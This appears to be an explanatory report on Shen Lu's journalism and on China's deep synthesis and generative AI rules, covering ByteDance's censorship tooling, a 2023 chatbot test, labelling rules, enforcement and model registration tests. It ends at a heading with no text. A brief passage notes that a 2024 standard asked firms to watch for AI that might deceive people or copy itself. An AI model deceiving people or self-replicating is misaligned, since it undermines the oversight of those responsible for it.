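# Shen Lu and the reporting of China's deep synthesis and generative AI rules

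## Who is Shen Lu, and what has she reported about China's AI rules?

Shen Lu is a journalist from Hangzhou who covered Chinese technology for the news site Protocol from January 2021 and for The Wall Street Journal from March 2022. While she was at the Journal, China introduced two sets of rules for AI that makes text, pictures, sound and video. The deep synthesis provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, cover algorithms that generate or alter such content, including deepfakes. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, cover services like ChatGPT. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of both and enforces them.

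She has no known article on either set of rules, but some of her work relates to them indirectly. In February 2021 she published a former employee's account of how ByteDance, TikTok's owner, censors its users in China. In March 2023 she spoke on a Journal podcast about how Chinese developers keep their chatbots off politics. The 2021 account is more useful here because the AI rules extend to chatbots a system in which companies police content for the state, and her source helped build part of that system.

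### Career

Lu has a bachelor's degree in journalism and art from the University of Iowa and a master's in business journalism from Northwestern University, according to The Wire China, an online magazine to which she contributed. Much of her early work was about people rather than companies. Her 2014 investigation of how the University of Iowa had failed to include its Chinese students in campus life won an award from the Society of Professional Journalists, and a story about women truck drivers won another prize in 2018. In 2019, she wrote about Chinese feminists who had moved abroad to rebuild their movement. That story was for ChinaFile, an online magazine where she was a research fellow. She also worked for CNN.

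Lu began covering technology as her beat at Protocol, where she was a founding reporter on the China team. She also wrote the Protocol China newsletter, according to *WSJ hires Lu to cover Chinese tech* (Ahmed, 2022), which reported her move to The Wall Street Journal. Protocol launched in February 2020 and closed less than three years later. At the Journal, her brief was "Chinese tech and more". In 2024 she explained on the paper's daily podcast, *WSJ Tech News Briefing*, how the bargain app Temu was trying to depend less on American shoppers. At the end of May 2025, Lu (2025) posted on Bluesky about a story she had done with her colleagues Liyan Qi and Ming Li on what American universities stood to lose if Washington targeted Chinese students' visas.

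She later left the Journal. Her Bluesky profile now reads "ex WSJ, Protocol, CNN", and her ChinaFile biography, updated in June 2026, lists the paper as a past employer. Neither gives a date or reason for her departure. She lives in New York and still writes.

### The regulator and the platforms

*A Red Flag?* (Abiri and Huang, 2023), a law journal note on China's approach to generative AI, describes the CAC as the country's primary regulator of internet information services. The CAC writes rules for what may appear online and sends companies instructions about particular content, but the companies do most of the censoring.

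Chinese regulation puts this duty on almost anyone who runs an online service. Abiri and Huang quote the 2016 rules for ride-hailing apps, which require a taxi-booking company to filter out harmful information, stop its transmission when it finds any, keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. A video platform with millions of users plainly has the same duty.

The practice goes back to the 1990s. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* quotes the founder of an internet company, who told a reporter in 1996 that when talk in her discussion groups became too political, "I cut them off." Blogs, search engines and social media companies later hired staff for the job. Companies posted more than 1.7 million censorship-related job advertisements between 2015 and 2022, according to an Open Technology Fund report that ChinaFile cites.

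Companies used to defer to regulators less readily. Chinese scholars call the early years of the country's data economy the "illegal rise", Abiri and Huang write, because companies grew by testing the limits of the law while the government tolerated it and sometimes helped. The government later shifted from tolerance to prevention and control. Eliot Chen, writing in The Wire China in March 2023, dates the change to the 2021 crackdown on technology companies. Since then, in Chen's account, companies such as Baidu and Alibaba have known the danger of getting ahead of the regulators, and the CAC and other authorities have set the pace.

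### Inside ByteDance

*I Helped Build ByteDance's Censorship Machine* (Lu, 2021) appeared on 18 February 2021, weeks after Lu joined Protocol. It tells the story of "Li An", a pseudonym for a former ByteDance employee whose technology team built content moderation tools. The article is written in the first person, "as told to" Lu, so its opinions are Li An's, not Lu's.

ByteDance employed about 20,000 moderators, both staff and contractors, to monitor content in China from "bases" in Tianjin, Chengdu, Jinan and other cities. As of early 2020, about 50 product staff and 100 to 150 software engineers supported them, and the engineers' tools also served the company's apps abroad, including TikTok. The number of moderators comes from one anonymous source, but it roughly fits other reporting. ChinaFile cites a Chinese outlet that in 2019 counted more than 3,000 ByteDance censors in one city.

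The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) sent directives to ByteDance's Content Quality Center, sometimes more than 100 in a day, and the center told different teams how to apply them. The directives covered old material as well as new, so staff had to search what users had already posted and decide whether it could stay.

Lu's source describes how the company censored livestreams. Software turned the audio into text. Algorithms compared the text with a long list of sensitive words, dates and names, which staff kept updating, and used language-processing models to assess whether the stream was risky enough for a person to watch. If a speaker used a term on the list, a moderator received the video clip and transcript and could end the broadcast, or suspend or delete the account. The Content Quality Center drew up special lists before politically sensitive dates, such as the anniversary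 of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. State media, government agencies and a few hugely popular influencers were on a white list and were not censored, because the company assumed they would comply.

Moderators who could not understand Uyghur asked several times for an algorithm that would detect the language and automatically cut off the stream. They did not want to be blamed for missing something the authorities might call separatism. Li An's team decided against it, mostly for practical reasons, since the company had too little Uyghur data and moderators already watched the most popular streams closely.

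Political speech made up a tiny part of what ByteDance deleted. Most deleted content was pornography, nudity, swearing, graphic images, unauthorized sales and copyright violations, and users mostly knew what not to say. Yet politics governed the whole operation, because platforms most feared missing a sensitive post and getting into trouble with the government. Li An calls this "a life-and-death matter" and remembers the dread when the moderation system went down for a few minutes. ByteDance was a young company without its older rivals' government connections. Li An recalls no major political trouble during those years and takes that as proof that the team did its job.

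A company that fears missing a prohibited post will pay for moderators itself, so a regulator does not need to read every post. The CAC's draft rules on generative AI, published in April 2023, applied the same arrangement to chatbots. The Japan Times (2023) reported that AI companies would have to follow the Communist Party's censorship rules, as websites and apps do.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because ByteDance's tools searched for things users had said, which a moderator could then delete. A chatbot's maker is responsible for what its own software writes, and deleting one answer does not stop the model from producing a similar one later.

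### The chatbot test of March 2023

The Journal tested four Chinese chatbots in mid-March 2023, a nervous moment for the industry. ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment. In February, according to Nikkei Asia, regulators had told companies such as Tencent and Ant to stop offering access to ChatGPT and to report any plans for their own chatbots. Baidu was about to unveil its chatbot, Ernie, and would disappoint investors by showing a recorded demonstration instead of a live one.

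According to The Wire China's summary, all four chatbots refused to engage with questions about Xi Jinping or Chinese politics. *Is Xi Jinping a good leader?* (2023), a summary of the Journal's report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, gives the fullest account of a single conversation. That conversation was with Gipi Talk, a chatbot built by a group of engineers in Shenzhen, which performed best of the four.

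The Journal first asked Gipi Talk the question in that headline, and the chatbot replied that it "couldn't pass a safety review". When asked why, it suggested changing the subject to technology, sports, travel or cooking, among other things. The Journal then asked whether they could talk about politics. Gipi Talk said of course, so long as both sides were respectful, and asked which aspect the user would like to discuss. When the Journal answered "Chinese politics", the chatbot repeated the line about the safety review. It gave the same refusal when the Journal asked to discuss American politics instead.

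In that exchange, the chatbot agreed to discuss politics and then, one line later, returned a stock refusal, so it probably had a separate filter that checked the text for forbidden subjects. Business Standard reported that Baidu supplied Gipi Talk's content moderation, which fits this explanation. An earlier Chinese chatbot, ChatYuan, behaved similarly during the few days it was online in February, when Xi's name in a prompt produced a warning about words that "violate rules".

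Filters of this kind are the cheaper of two methods that Chen describes in The Wire China. A developer can keep unwanted material out of a model's training data, or leave it in and block the output. Social media companies had used the second method for years, with keyword blacklists and algorithms like those in Lu's ByteDance article. They already had the staff, software and word lists, which Chen suggests gave Chinese companies a head start. The website China Digital Times published a leaked list of over 35,000 banned search terms related to Xi, including puns on his name.

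But filters miss some of what they are meant to block, and they also block too much. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, pointed out to Chen that an image generator that refuses to draw a bloody horse may still draw one lying in a pool of red liquid. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, expected "a fundamental trade off between usefulness and control over content", and Gipi Talk's refusal to discuss American politics is a small example of it.

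Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Chen that ChatGPT's training also steered it away from political and religious topics. Western regulators had so far tolerated occasional unwanted answers, but Chen doubted that China's would. Chinese censorship also affected foreign products. Freedom House (2023), an American organization that monitors political freedom, described tests in which Radio Free Asia asked ChatGPT sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre were inconsistent, which Freedom House attributed to the party's greater control over online material in simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland.

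The Journal concluded that censored chatbots, together with rigid digital borders, could strengthen ideological control in China and further isolate the country from the rest of the internet. That was a forecast, and a test of four chatbots offers little evidence for it, though it is enough to show that developers were blocking questions about Xi. The date of the test may matter more than its size, because developers were already filtering their chatbots in mid-March, when the deep synthesis provisions had been in force for two months but the CAC had not yet published even a draft of its generative AI rules. This is much as would be expected of companies used to the system Li An described.

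It is less clear who at the Journal ran the test. Freedom House credits "Wall Street Journal reporters" without naming them. Lu was the guest on The Wall Street Journal's *For Chinese AI Chatbots, Politics Is Off-Limits* (2023), a podcast episode of 16 March, the same day that Business Standard summarized the findings. She may well have worked on the test, but her appearance on the podcast doesn't establish that, so this report credits the newspaper.

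### Other reporters on the same story

Karen Hao, then a colleague of Lu's, wrote the Journal's January 2023 article on the deep synthesis provisions. Hao was also the guest on The Wall Street Journal's *Can Deepfakes Be Regulated?* (2023), a podcast episode released two days after the provisions took effect. The episode discussed why limits on deepfakes would be hard to enforce and why other governments would be watching China's attempt.

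Shen Lu can also be confused with Xinmei Shen, a technology reporter at the South China Morning Post in Hong Kong. Xinmei Shen analyzed the draft rules on generative AI for the newspaper's podcast *Who makes the rules for AI chatbots?*, which compared China's approach with those of the United States and Europe. Two weeks before the interim measures took effect, she reported that Apple had removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese app store.

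## What do the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures require?

Both sets of rules make the company that offers an AI service responsible for what the service produces. The deep synthesis provisions mostly target deception. They require providers to identify their users, review what those users make and label it as artificial. The interim measures on generative AI add duties on training data and on the political content of a model's answers. Both are regulations rather than laws passed by China's legislature, and they rely mainly on older laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, for penalties.

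### The deep synthesis provisions

The CAC published a draft of the deep synthesis provisions on 28 January 2022 and signed the final version on 25 November with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security. According to Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024), the rules grew out of official alarm over face-swap videos, and Chinese technology companies nudged regulators away from the term "deepfakes" and towards the bland "deep synthesis". In a note to the draft, the CAC said that a Communist Party plan for 2020–2025 had called for rules on deepfakes and that criminals were using the technology to defame people and to impersonate them for fraud. The note follows the English translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions* (2022).

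AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English version of the final text, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Article 23 defines deep synthesis very broadly. The definition covers face swapping and voice conversion, but also music generation, photo restoration, 3D reconstruction and "question-and-answer dialogues", so the rules applied to chatbots from the start.

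Most of the duties apply to providers. Companies that supply the underlying technology, such as a firm whose voice model runs inside someone else's app, are "technical supporters" and have some of the same duties. The rules also apply to users, meaning anyone who makes or spreads content with a provider's service.

Article 6 of the deep synthesis provisions bars anyone from using deep synthesis for anything the law already prohibits, including content that endangers national security or harms "the image of the nation". It also bans providers and users from making or spreading fake news, a term the provisions do not define. The draft had banned "false information" in general.

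Under Article 9, providers must verify users' real identities, for example by mobile number or identity card, and may not let unverified users publish anything. Article 10 requires them to review users' inputs and the outputs, by software or by hand, and to keep a database of features for recognizing illegal and "negative" content. When they find such content, they must deal with it, keep records and report it. These requirements closely resemble the system Li An described at ByteDance.

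If a tool can edit faces or voices, its provider must prompt users to notify the person whose face or voice is being edited and obtain that person's separate consent (Article 14). The provider must also assess the tool's security risks, either itself or through a specialist firm (Article 15).

The provisions require two kinds of label. Everything that users generate or edit must carry a mark that does not interfere with its use (Article 16). Content that might mislead the public also needs a conspicuous label (Article 17). This applies to chatbots and writing tools that imitate people, synthetic voices, generated or swapped faces, realistic virtual scenes, and other services that generate or significantly alter content. Article 18 forbids anyone to remove or hide the labels.

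The draft was stricter about missing labels. It required providers that discovered unlabelled content to stop its spread immediately until it was labelled, and it allowed fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000) for providers that refused to correct violations. The final text omits both clauses and leaves punishment to "relevant laws and administrative regulations" (Article 22).

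### An example: an app that clones voices

Suppose an app lets users clone a voice from a recording and have it read typed text aloud. Before offering this, the company must assess the tool's security risks, because a voice is biometric information. If the app counts as a public-opinion service, the company must also register its algorithm with the CAC and carry out the security assessment the state requires of such services (Articles 19 and 20).

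A user then signs up with a phone number and uploads a recording of a friend. Article 14 requires the app to prompt the user to tell the friend and get consent, but it does not expressly require the company to check that the friend agreed. This looks like a weak point, since people who would misuse a cloned voice are less likely to ask for consent.

The company has to review the typed words and the finished clip, embed a mark in the file, keep a log and add a label that listeners will notice. If the clip later turns out to spread false information, the company must act to dispel the rumor and report the matter to the authorities (Article 11). It can warn the user or close the account.

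One case suggests that much depends on whether anyone follows these steps. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes videos that used a clone of Xiaomi founder Lei Jun's voice to complain about traffic jams and holiday schedules and hurl vulgar insults. The videos drew more than 120 million views. Lei, whose company makes phones, raised the problem at the National People's Congress in 2025, two years after the provisions took effect.

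### Why a second set of rules followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the three agencies signed the deep synthesis provisions. On 11 April 2023, three months after the provisions took effect, the CAC published draft rules on generative AI.

In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert reactions to the draft generative AI measures, Matt Sheehan noted that the draft listed almost the same outputs as the deep synthesis provisions, except that "code" replaced "virtual scenes". In his account, the CAC had written the earlier provisions with deepfakes in mind. They mentioned text, but the CAC had not designed them for tens of millions of people talking to chatbots. It could respond quickly because it already had tools to reuse, above all the algorithm registry.

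Paul Triolo of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, argued that keywords would not work on software that composes a new answer to every question. Censors were used to looking for forbidden terms in searches and messages. The CAC therefore had to push companies towards "political alignment" while they were still developing their models. Triolo probably overstated the point, since a filter had apparently kept Gipi Talk off the subject of Xi. But a filter can only stop a model from answering, so if the authorities want a model that answers political questions acceptably, its developer has to work on the model and its data.

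The draft generative AI measures set requirements for training data. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who was then also on OpenAI's board, singled these out as a significant difference from the deep synthesis provisions, which covered training data only briefly.

### From draft to final text

Seven agencies issued the final version in July 2023. The table compares the April draft, as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

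| | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI products, and offering services to the public (Art. 2) | Services to the public in mainland China; research and in-house use exempt (Art. 2) |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Providers take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Providers take effective measures to improve its quality, including its truth and accuracy (Art. 7) |
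| Security assessment | Every service, before it opens to the public (Art. 6) | Public-opinion services (Art. 17) |
| Real names | Required of users (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| Prohibited output | Filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining (Art. 15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report it; no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warning, public criticism or order to correct; in serious cases suspension and a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | The same without the fine (Art. 21) |

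The changes to output and data matter most to developers. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, pointed out in the same forum that language models learn patterns in text and have no built-in check for truth. A company therefore could not honestly have promised that everything its chatbot wrote would be accurate, but it can promise to take measures to improve accuracy.

The final measures narrowed the scope of the April draft, but the change is easy to exaggerate. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* treats the words "to the public" as an important addition, although the draft already contained them. The draft lacked an explicit exemption. Toner had noticed that its opening seemed to cover research, while the later articles dealt only with providers. The final text exempts laboratories and companies that keep their models away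 from the mainland public.

The missing real-name clause may also matter less than it seems. Jia and Wang (2023) concluded in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that people could now technically use generative AI services anonymously. But most generative AI is also deep synthesis, and Article 9 of the earlier provisions still requires providers to verify their users. Jia and Wang also noted that the final text no longer expressly requires the security assessment to come before launch, though in practice a public chatbot still needs the regulator's acceptance first.

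Some changes to the draft have attracted less comment. The draft would have banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed, but the final measures dropped that ban. They also narrowed the duty to prevent addiction and overreliance from all users to minors.

The political core survived almost intact. The draft wanted generated content to "reflect" the core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Article 4 of the final text requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content already prohibited by law, such as material that:

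- incites subversion of the state or the overthrow of the socialist system;
- endangers national security and interests or harms the nation's image;
- incites separatism or undermines national unity and social stability;
- advocates terrorism or extremism;
- promotes ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination;
- is violent or obscene;
- is false and harmful.

The final generative AI measures dropped a vague ban on anything that "may upset economic order or social order" but added one on harming the nation's image, which the deep synthesis provisions already covered.

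Providers also remain responsible, as producers, for the content their models generate (Article 9), even when they supply a model to other companies through a programming interface (API). Toner had called this "appealingly simple" but expected it to cause problems in practice, because it would make the developer liable for a client's decisions about how to design an app or restrict its users. The final text has no rule for dividing responsibility between the developer and the client.

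### Why did the regulators soften the draft?

The China Project thought the lighter burden was "likely" the result of consultation with industry. The three-month deadline would have forced companies to retrain models outside their normal development cycles, which would have been especially hard on open-source developers. The article also noted that the CAC had issued the draft alone, but the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Ministry of Science and Technology also signed the final text. Both are listed above the industry and police ministries. The China Project expected the science ministry to act as a counterweight to the CAC, whose concern is security and control of information.

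Jia and Wang emphasize economic policy more. The measures came out a day after Premier Li Qiang met the leading internet companies and gave them what Jia and Wang call a booster shot. The planning agency had just endorsed some of the companies' technology projects, especially in AI. In their view, China's leaders wanted to balance development and security and feared stifling important innovation.

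Neither Toner nor The China Project gives competition with the United States as the reason the rules were softened, though it is a plausible one. In April, before the softening, Toner predicted that the data rules would make it hard for Chinese developers to assemble the huge datasets they needed to keep pace with international rivals. The China Project mentioned American export controls on advanced chips to explain why the final text encourages companies to share computing power.

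These explanations are compatible, and all rest on timing, signatures and wording, since no account from inside the drafting process supports any of them. The history of the deep synthesis provisions gives some support to the explanations that stress procedure. The CAC also issued that draft alone, other agencies joined for the final version, and the final version omitted a fine of the same size. That happened in 2022, before ChatGPT and before Li Qiang's meeting. Some softening may simply be normal when other ministries and the companies that would be bound by the rules respond to a CAC draft.

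### Labels since September 2025

Article 12 of the interim measures refers providers to the deep synthesis provisions for labelling, but those provisions leave a lot open, such as what counts as a "conspicuous" label on a sound clip. The CAC and three other agencies filled in the details in March 2025 with separate labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025 (Mok, 2025, *Measures for Labeling Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence*).

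AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) defines an explicit label as one that people can see or hear. An implicit label sits in the file's metadata and contains the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The voice-cloning app now has to put a spoken notice or a recognizable rhythm in the clip, or a notice in its interface. Any file the user exports must also carry its own explicit label. A mandatory national standard sets out the label formats, according to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*, a law firm's summary.

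In a larger change, platforms must now check what people upload, even if it was made with another company's tool. If the metadata contains a label, the platform must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the uploader declares the content AI-generated, the platform must say that it may be. If the platform finds only traces of AI generation, it must say that the content is suspected of being AI-generated. This partly restores the clause on unlabelled content that the CAC dropped in 2022, but platforms now have to add a warning, whereas the old draft would have had them stop the content from spreading.

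Users must declare AI-generated content when they post it, and nobody may remove labels or supply tools for removing them. However, a provider may give a user a copy without an explicit label on request, if the provider keeps the relevant logs for at least six months and the service agreement makes clear that the duty to label passes to the user (Article 9).

### Enforcement in 2026

Li (2026) reports in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* that the first major action against unlabelled AI content since labels became mandatory came in February 2026. Platforms penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). The violations included invented incidents and impersonations of public figures.

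In April the CAC found that three ByteDance products had failed to label AI content effectively: the video editor Jianying, known abroad as CapCut, the virtual-character app Catbox, and the image and video generator Jimeng. Jiang (2026) reported in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* that local authorities had summoned the operators, issued warnings, ordered corrections and penalized the staff responsible. Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details of the penalties.

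Two broader drives have produced much larger numbers, but neither set of figures covers only the labelling of AI content. One drive concerns labels on short videos of every kind. Xinhuanet's *CAC Deals Strictly with Accounts and Platforms over Improper Short-Video Labels* (2026) reported in July that, in about two months, platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos, acted against 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added labels 1.275 million times. Its examples are staged scenes passed off as real, such as actors posing as struggling delivery riders, and it does not mention AI in any of them.

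The other drive, which began in April, targets the misuse of AI. In its first phase, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and took down nine open-source datasets, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *China's Cyberspace Administration Tackles Disorder in AI Applications* (2026). Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by 2 September the second phase had led to the removal of 5.61 million items and action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The examples in National Business Daily's account of the CAC notice (2026) include fake disaster footage, celebrities' faces swapped into vulgar dance videos, and AI parodies of classic novels such as *Journey to the West*. Many of these would be violations even if labelled. The totals come from the regulator and include no estimate of how much unlabelled material stayed online.

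*Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) describes two cases that the CAC published on 15 September. In one, a company in Sichuan ran a small chatbot and image generator inside the messaging app WeChat. Its output had no visible or metadata labels, exported files were also unlabelled, and the company had skipped the security assessment. The regulator ordered the service offline, citing the deep synthesis provisions among other rules.

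The second company, in Jiangsu, ran two websites that passed users' questions to other firms' models through their APIs. It received a warning and an order to make corrections under the interim measures because it had not done a security assessment either. The case partly answers Toner's question about who is responsible when one company builds on another's model, because the Jiangsu firm could not leave compliance to the models' developers. HexCode cautions that not every product that calls another firm's model will need its own assessment.

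## How does a Chinese language model get permission to reach the public?

The interim measures do not require a license for chatbots. Article 23 requires providers to get a permit only where another law demands one. Article 17 requires services that can influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC, but it does not stop companies from launching before the CAC replies. In practice companies wait, because a public chatbot also needs a model registration, which the measures never mention. The CAC can withhold registration until it is satisfied with how the model answers.

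### How a filing became an approval

The algorithm registry is older than ChatGPT. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rules behind it to 2017, when the Communist Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms were selecting what people read. The resulting rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and set up the registry. A company had to tell the CAC how it trained and used an algorithm, name the datasets and attach its own assessment of the algorithm's security. The CAC publishes a shortened version of each filing online.

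Under those rules, companies had ten working days after launch to file. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes that this deadline suggests regulators wanted a record of algorithms already in use rather than a check before launch. The deep synthesis provisions reused the registry, and Baidu filed its Ernie model twice, once as the provider of a consumer app and once as a technical supporter for business customers.

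The interim measures refer to the same registry, but the CAC added a second procedure. In the summer of 2023, regulators relied on a 2018 security assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police. Some lawyers called this "security assessment 2.0". Once the final measures were out, the CAC ran the process alone, and it became what lawyers now call model registration. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later," one lawyer told Bit Wise. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), explains that a generative AI product still needs both an algorithm filing with the central CAC and a separate filing with the provincial office.

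Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several lawyers who had taken companies through both the algorithm filing and the model registration. The filing was largely a formality, and the registration was much harder.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, an expert on Chinese regulation, wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with a local CAC office. Matt Sheehan concluded that regulators had turned registration into something like a license by withholding acceptance. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline. Formally, though, no application fails. A company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time.

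### The company's own tests

A company that has trained its own chatbot usually starts with the algorithm registry, and most of its work then goes into the security assessment. TC260, a standards committee associated with the CAC, set out the tests for this assessment in February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard based on that document, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu and Alibaba helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the second. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) judged that the committee's standards were still highly burdensome but generally gave developers a clearer way to comply.

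Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, from inciting subversion to pornography, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy, and wrong or useless answers in fields such as medicine.

The company has to check each source of training data and drop any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It filters what remains and then tests both the data and the model. These are the minimum tests in the 2024 document:

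| What the company tests | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 random items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions it should not refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

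The national standard keeps the sizes of the question banks, the marks for training data and the 90% mark for answers.

A model can pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000, counted in its raw output before any filter is applied. This makes the test stricter than it looks beside the fear of a single missed post that Li An described at ByteDance. To reach 90%, a company has to train the model to answer acceptably, because adding a filter like the one that apparently kept Gipi Talk off politics in March 2023 would not change the score. The company must also screen what users type, and it needs a library of at least 10,000 filter keywords, which it should update every week. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, reports that companies have to submit the keywords when they file.

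A chatbot that refuses every political question would fail because of the limit on refusals. The questions a model should answer have to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The answers must not harm the nation's image or undermine national unity, so for many of these questions the safest answer is presumably the official one.

The two documents differ in some details. The 2024 version told companies to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending their service. The national standard lets each company set the number. The 2024 version also barred companies from training on information that China blocks online, but the national standard's rules on data sources omit this ban. The 2024 version asked companies to watch for AI that might deceive people,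 copy itself or help make biological weapons, but it included no test for any of this.

A company may run the assessment itself or hire an agency. Under the 2024 document, at least three people must sign an in-house report: the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side. They can report that the company does not meet a requirement if they explain why and describe either an equally effective measure or a plan to comply, so the pass marks are not absolute. The national standard is also formally a recommended one. In a note to the standard's English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions how enforceable the stricter parts are, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and the speed at which they release new models.

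### What The Wall Street Journal found

The Journal has reported on the tests at least twice. In July 2024 it wrote that companies were preparing between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to check whether their models gave safe answers, at least ten times the minimum of 2,000 in the published document. Regulators may have been asking for more than the minimum, or companies may have over-prepared because they did not know what officials would ask.

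In December 2025 the Journal's Stu Woo reported that specialized agencies had sprung up to help companies pass a 2,000-question ideological test. *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, Telecomlive's summary of the article, likens the agencies to test-prep services and reports that a model must refuse at least 95% of the prompts designed to draw out subversive or politically sensitive content.

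Both numbers had been in the committee's document since February 2024, so the change in November 2025 was mainly to their status. The 2,000 questions are the smallest question bank the standard allows, and the company has to build it, so calling them a "test" is slightly misleading. Officials later use their own questions, which the CAC has not published.

### Review and publication

The company submits its assessment, user agreement, data annotation rules, keyword list and test questions. It also creates accounts so the provincial CAC office can test the model. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again. Everyone Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the content of the answers was central.

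Bit Wise's sources gave different accounts of who ran the tests. Some said that provincial offices did, and others said that those offices only forwarded the documents to the central CAC. Practice may differ between provinces. Some lawyers also said that the CAC had outsourced the testing to other institutions, but Bit Wise could not find out which.

The process typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. Local governments have an interest in speeding it up. According to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials said at a February 2026 press conference that one-on-one guidance had cut the average there to two months. Beijing then had 216 registered models, more than any other city or province.

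Once the CAC accepts a model, the provincial office announces it and the central CAC adds it to a national list. The provider must display the model's name and filing number prominently in its product. Officials stay in touch with the company after launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

The first approvals came at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the interim measures took effect, and Baidu opened Ernie to the general public on 31 August. Some news reports counted eight approved companies and institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, including Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu, SenseTime and MiniMax. Others counted eleven by adding Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek, which have their headquarters elsewhere.

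The list had grown to 64 services by the end of 2023 and 302 a year later, according to CAC figures in an article by Cui (2025) in China Daily. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported a total of 748 at the end of 2025. In the latest count, 1,245 services had completed model registration by 31 October 2026, 133 of them in the previous two months, according to the CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

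These totals do not show how strict the process is, because the CAC publishes only the models it accepts. In May 2024 the Chinese technology site 36Kr counted 305 models in the country, and about 45% of them were registered. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

### Who can skip the full process

The exemption for models not offered to the mainland public covers internal tools, unpublished research and services sold only abroad. But industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read "public" broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers.

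Apps that call an already registered model through an API follow a lighter procedure and register with the local CAC office. According to the notice of 20 November, 955 such apps and features had been registered, 224 of them since the end of August. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model or runs its own copy has to go through the full process, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which sells help with these filings.

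The 2024 document also required any company building on another firm's model to use one that had been through the process. This in effect rules out a public Chinese chatbot that runs on an unregistered American model. Article 20 of the interim measures covers foreign services offered directly to people in China, but it provides only a sanction. The CAC can have other agencies use "technical measures" against services that break the rules.

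The rules also apply to models that run on the user's own device. Three of the services registered in September and October 2026 run on phones. The national standard requires such models to check their output against a keyword library even when the phone is offline, and to keep logs that the company can collect later.

### Do Chinese models answer differently?

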